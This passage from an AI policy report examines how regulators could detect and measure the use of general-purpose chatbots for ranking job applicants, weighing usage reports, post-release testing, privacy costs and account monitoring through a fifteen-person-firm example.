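A regulator would get more from a short report organised by legal categories than from a long one about "writing" and "practical guidance". For hiring, the entries might look like this:

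| Part of the report | Entry for hiring |
|---|---|
| Legal risk class | Share of requests to rank, score or reject applicants, separate from cover letters |
| Product | The same share for consumer chat, business accounts, the API and agents |
| Known harms | Complaints, failed tests and confirmed incidents, with the model version and any fix |
| Uncertainty | Sample size, the classifier's error rates, and accounts the provider could not examine |

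The line on uncertainty matters most for rare uses. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of sampled requests as ranking applicants. In checks, it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. The best estimate of the true share is then (0.15% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.06%, less than half the flagged share. If the false-alarm rate were 0.08%, the estimate would be 0.09%, and if it were 0.12%, 0.04%. An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can therefore double the estimated share of requests that rank applicants.

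Neither EU law nor US federal law appears to require a provider to publish such a report. Stein and colleagues point to Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act, which require monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. But those articles concern high-risk systems, so they would not produce figures on a chatbot's use in hiring if its provider had properly excluded that use. The US inventory covers only federal agencies. The EU's AI Office can question a provider about use, but that does not give the public regular figures.

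### Testing and monitoring after release

A perfect report on uses would still leave the transfer gap. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site that doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's official views, proposes how to organise better tests:

1. Combine standard tests with versions adapted to particular languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout a system's life.
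3. Develop qualified examiners and clear ways to explain results, while protecting companies' secrets.
4. Give model developers and the firms that deploy their models different tests.
5. Draw on many countries and groups, and build on existing work to keep pace with the technology.

Testing throughout a system's life and giving deployers their own tests would help most when uses are not known in advance, because a deployer knows how it uses the system even when the developer does not. But the roadmap does not settle who must pay or which test results should take a product off the market. It allows for both voluntary and compulsory testing, and argues that shared standards would lower costs in either case.

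Governments have made more progress on testing before release. The roadmap counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers. A June 2026 executive order set up another voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models. A regulator would not learn from any of this how well an employer's chatbot sorts applicants six months after a model update.

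Stein and colleagues want governments to connect three kinds of information after a model's release: which products use it, what people do with those products, and what harm follows. Suppose usage data showed that many employers screened CVs with the same few models. A bias found in one of those models would then be urgent, because it could lead many employers to reject the same people.

The precedents in other fields are encouraging but mixed. The FDA can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it after monitoring patients. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. Harm from AI is harder to notice, because a doctor may see a patient's reaction to a drug, while a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. Independent monitors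 also need money and access, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor.

### The privacy cost of watching users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and employers' secrets. Nicholas warns that people who fear exposure may avoid uses that would help them. Williams and colleagues add that a duty to monitor could lead developers to store chats for long periods. Publishing only totals greatly reduces the exposure, but a machine still has to read the sampled conversations. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no data. A monitoring law would have to override those agreements or leave those accounts unmonitored, even though much professional use takes place in them.

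Finding the people responsible for a use requires a much larger intrusion than counting how often it occurs. To count a use, a company could apply safeguards like those behind OpenAI's published statistics. Because these safeguards hide individuals, a regulator could not use the results to find a particular employer. To find one, the provider would have to check all its accounts and keep the link between a conversation and a customer. This would also expose people who never chose to use the product, such as applicants whose résumés a recruiter pastes in.

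### A small firm ranks its applicants

Suppose a firm with fifteen employees subscribes to a general assistant. The office manager pastes in forty résumés, asks for the best five and interviews only those five. The firm has not modified the model, bought recruitment software or told anyone. The EU's high-risk list is meant to cover this kind of use. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

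| Proposal | Would it detect the firm? | What else it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management duties for the provider | No | Lead the provider to test résumé ranking |
| Information passed down the chain | No | Warn the manager about known faults |
| Handing over the model | No | Little, since the firm probably could not run it |
| Duties for downstream developers | No | Nothing, since the firm modified nothing |
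| Purpose limits | Only if the provider checks requests | Make the use unlawful |
| Compulsory reports from employers | Only if they cover small firms and the manager answers honestly | Show which jobs are affected |
| Independent surveys | No, if answers are anonymous | Estimate how many firms do this |
| Provider's report of totals | No | Count the request, if the sample includes it |
| Testing after release | No | Find a bias in the rankings |
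| Monitoring of individual accounts | Probably | Let the provider warn or block the firm |

Only account monitoring has a good chance of finding the firm without its cooperation, because the request is easy to recognise. But the provider could not see whether the manager also read all forty résumés. Monitoring would wrongly flag a lecturer preparing a class on recruitment, and it could miss a manager who asked about one applicant at a time. A firm could also avoid monitoring by running a downloaded model.

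A provider could also have the assistant tell the manager, before ranking any applicants, that hiring law may apply and what the firm would have to do. The provider would not have to store a record or report to an authority, but the regulator would learn nothing and the manager could ignore the warning. Still, a fifteen-person firm may well not know that it has any duties, and the warning would reach the manager before the firm had rejected anyone.
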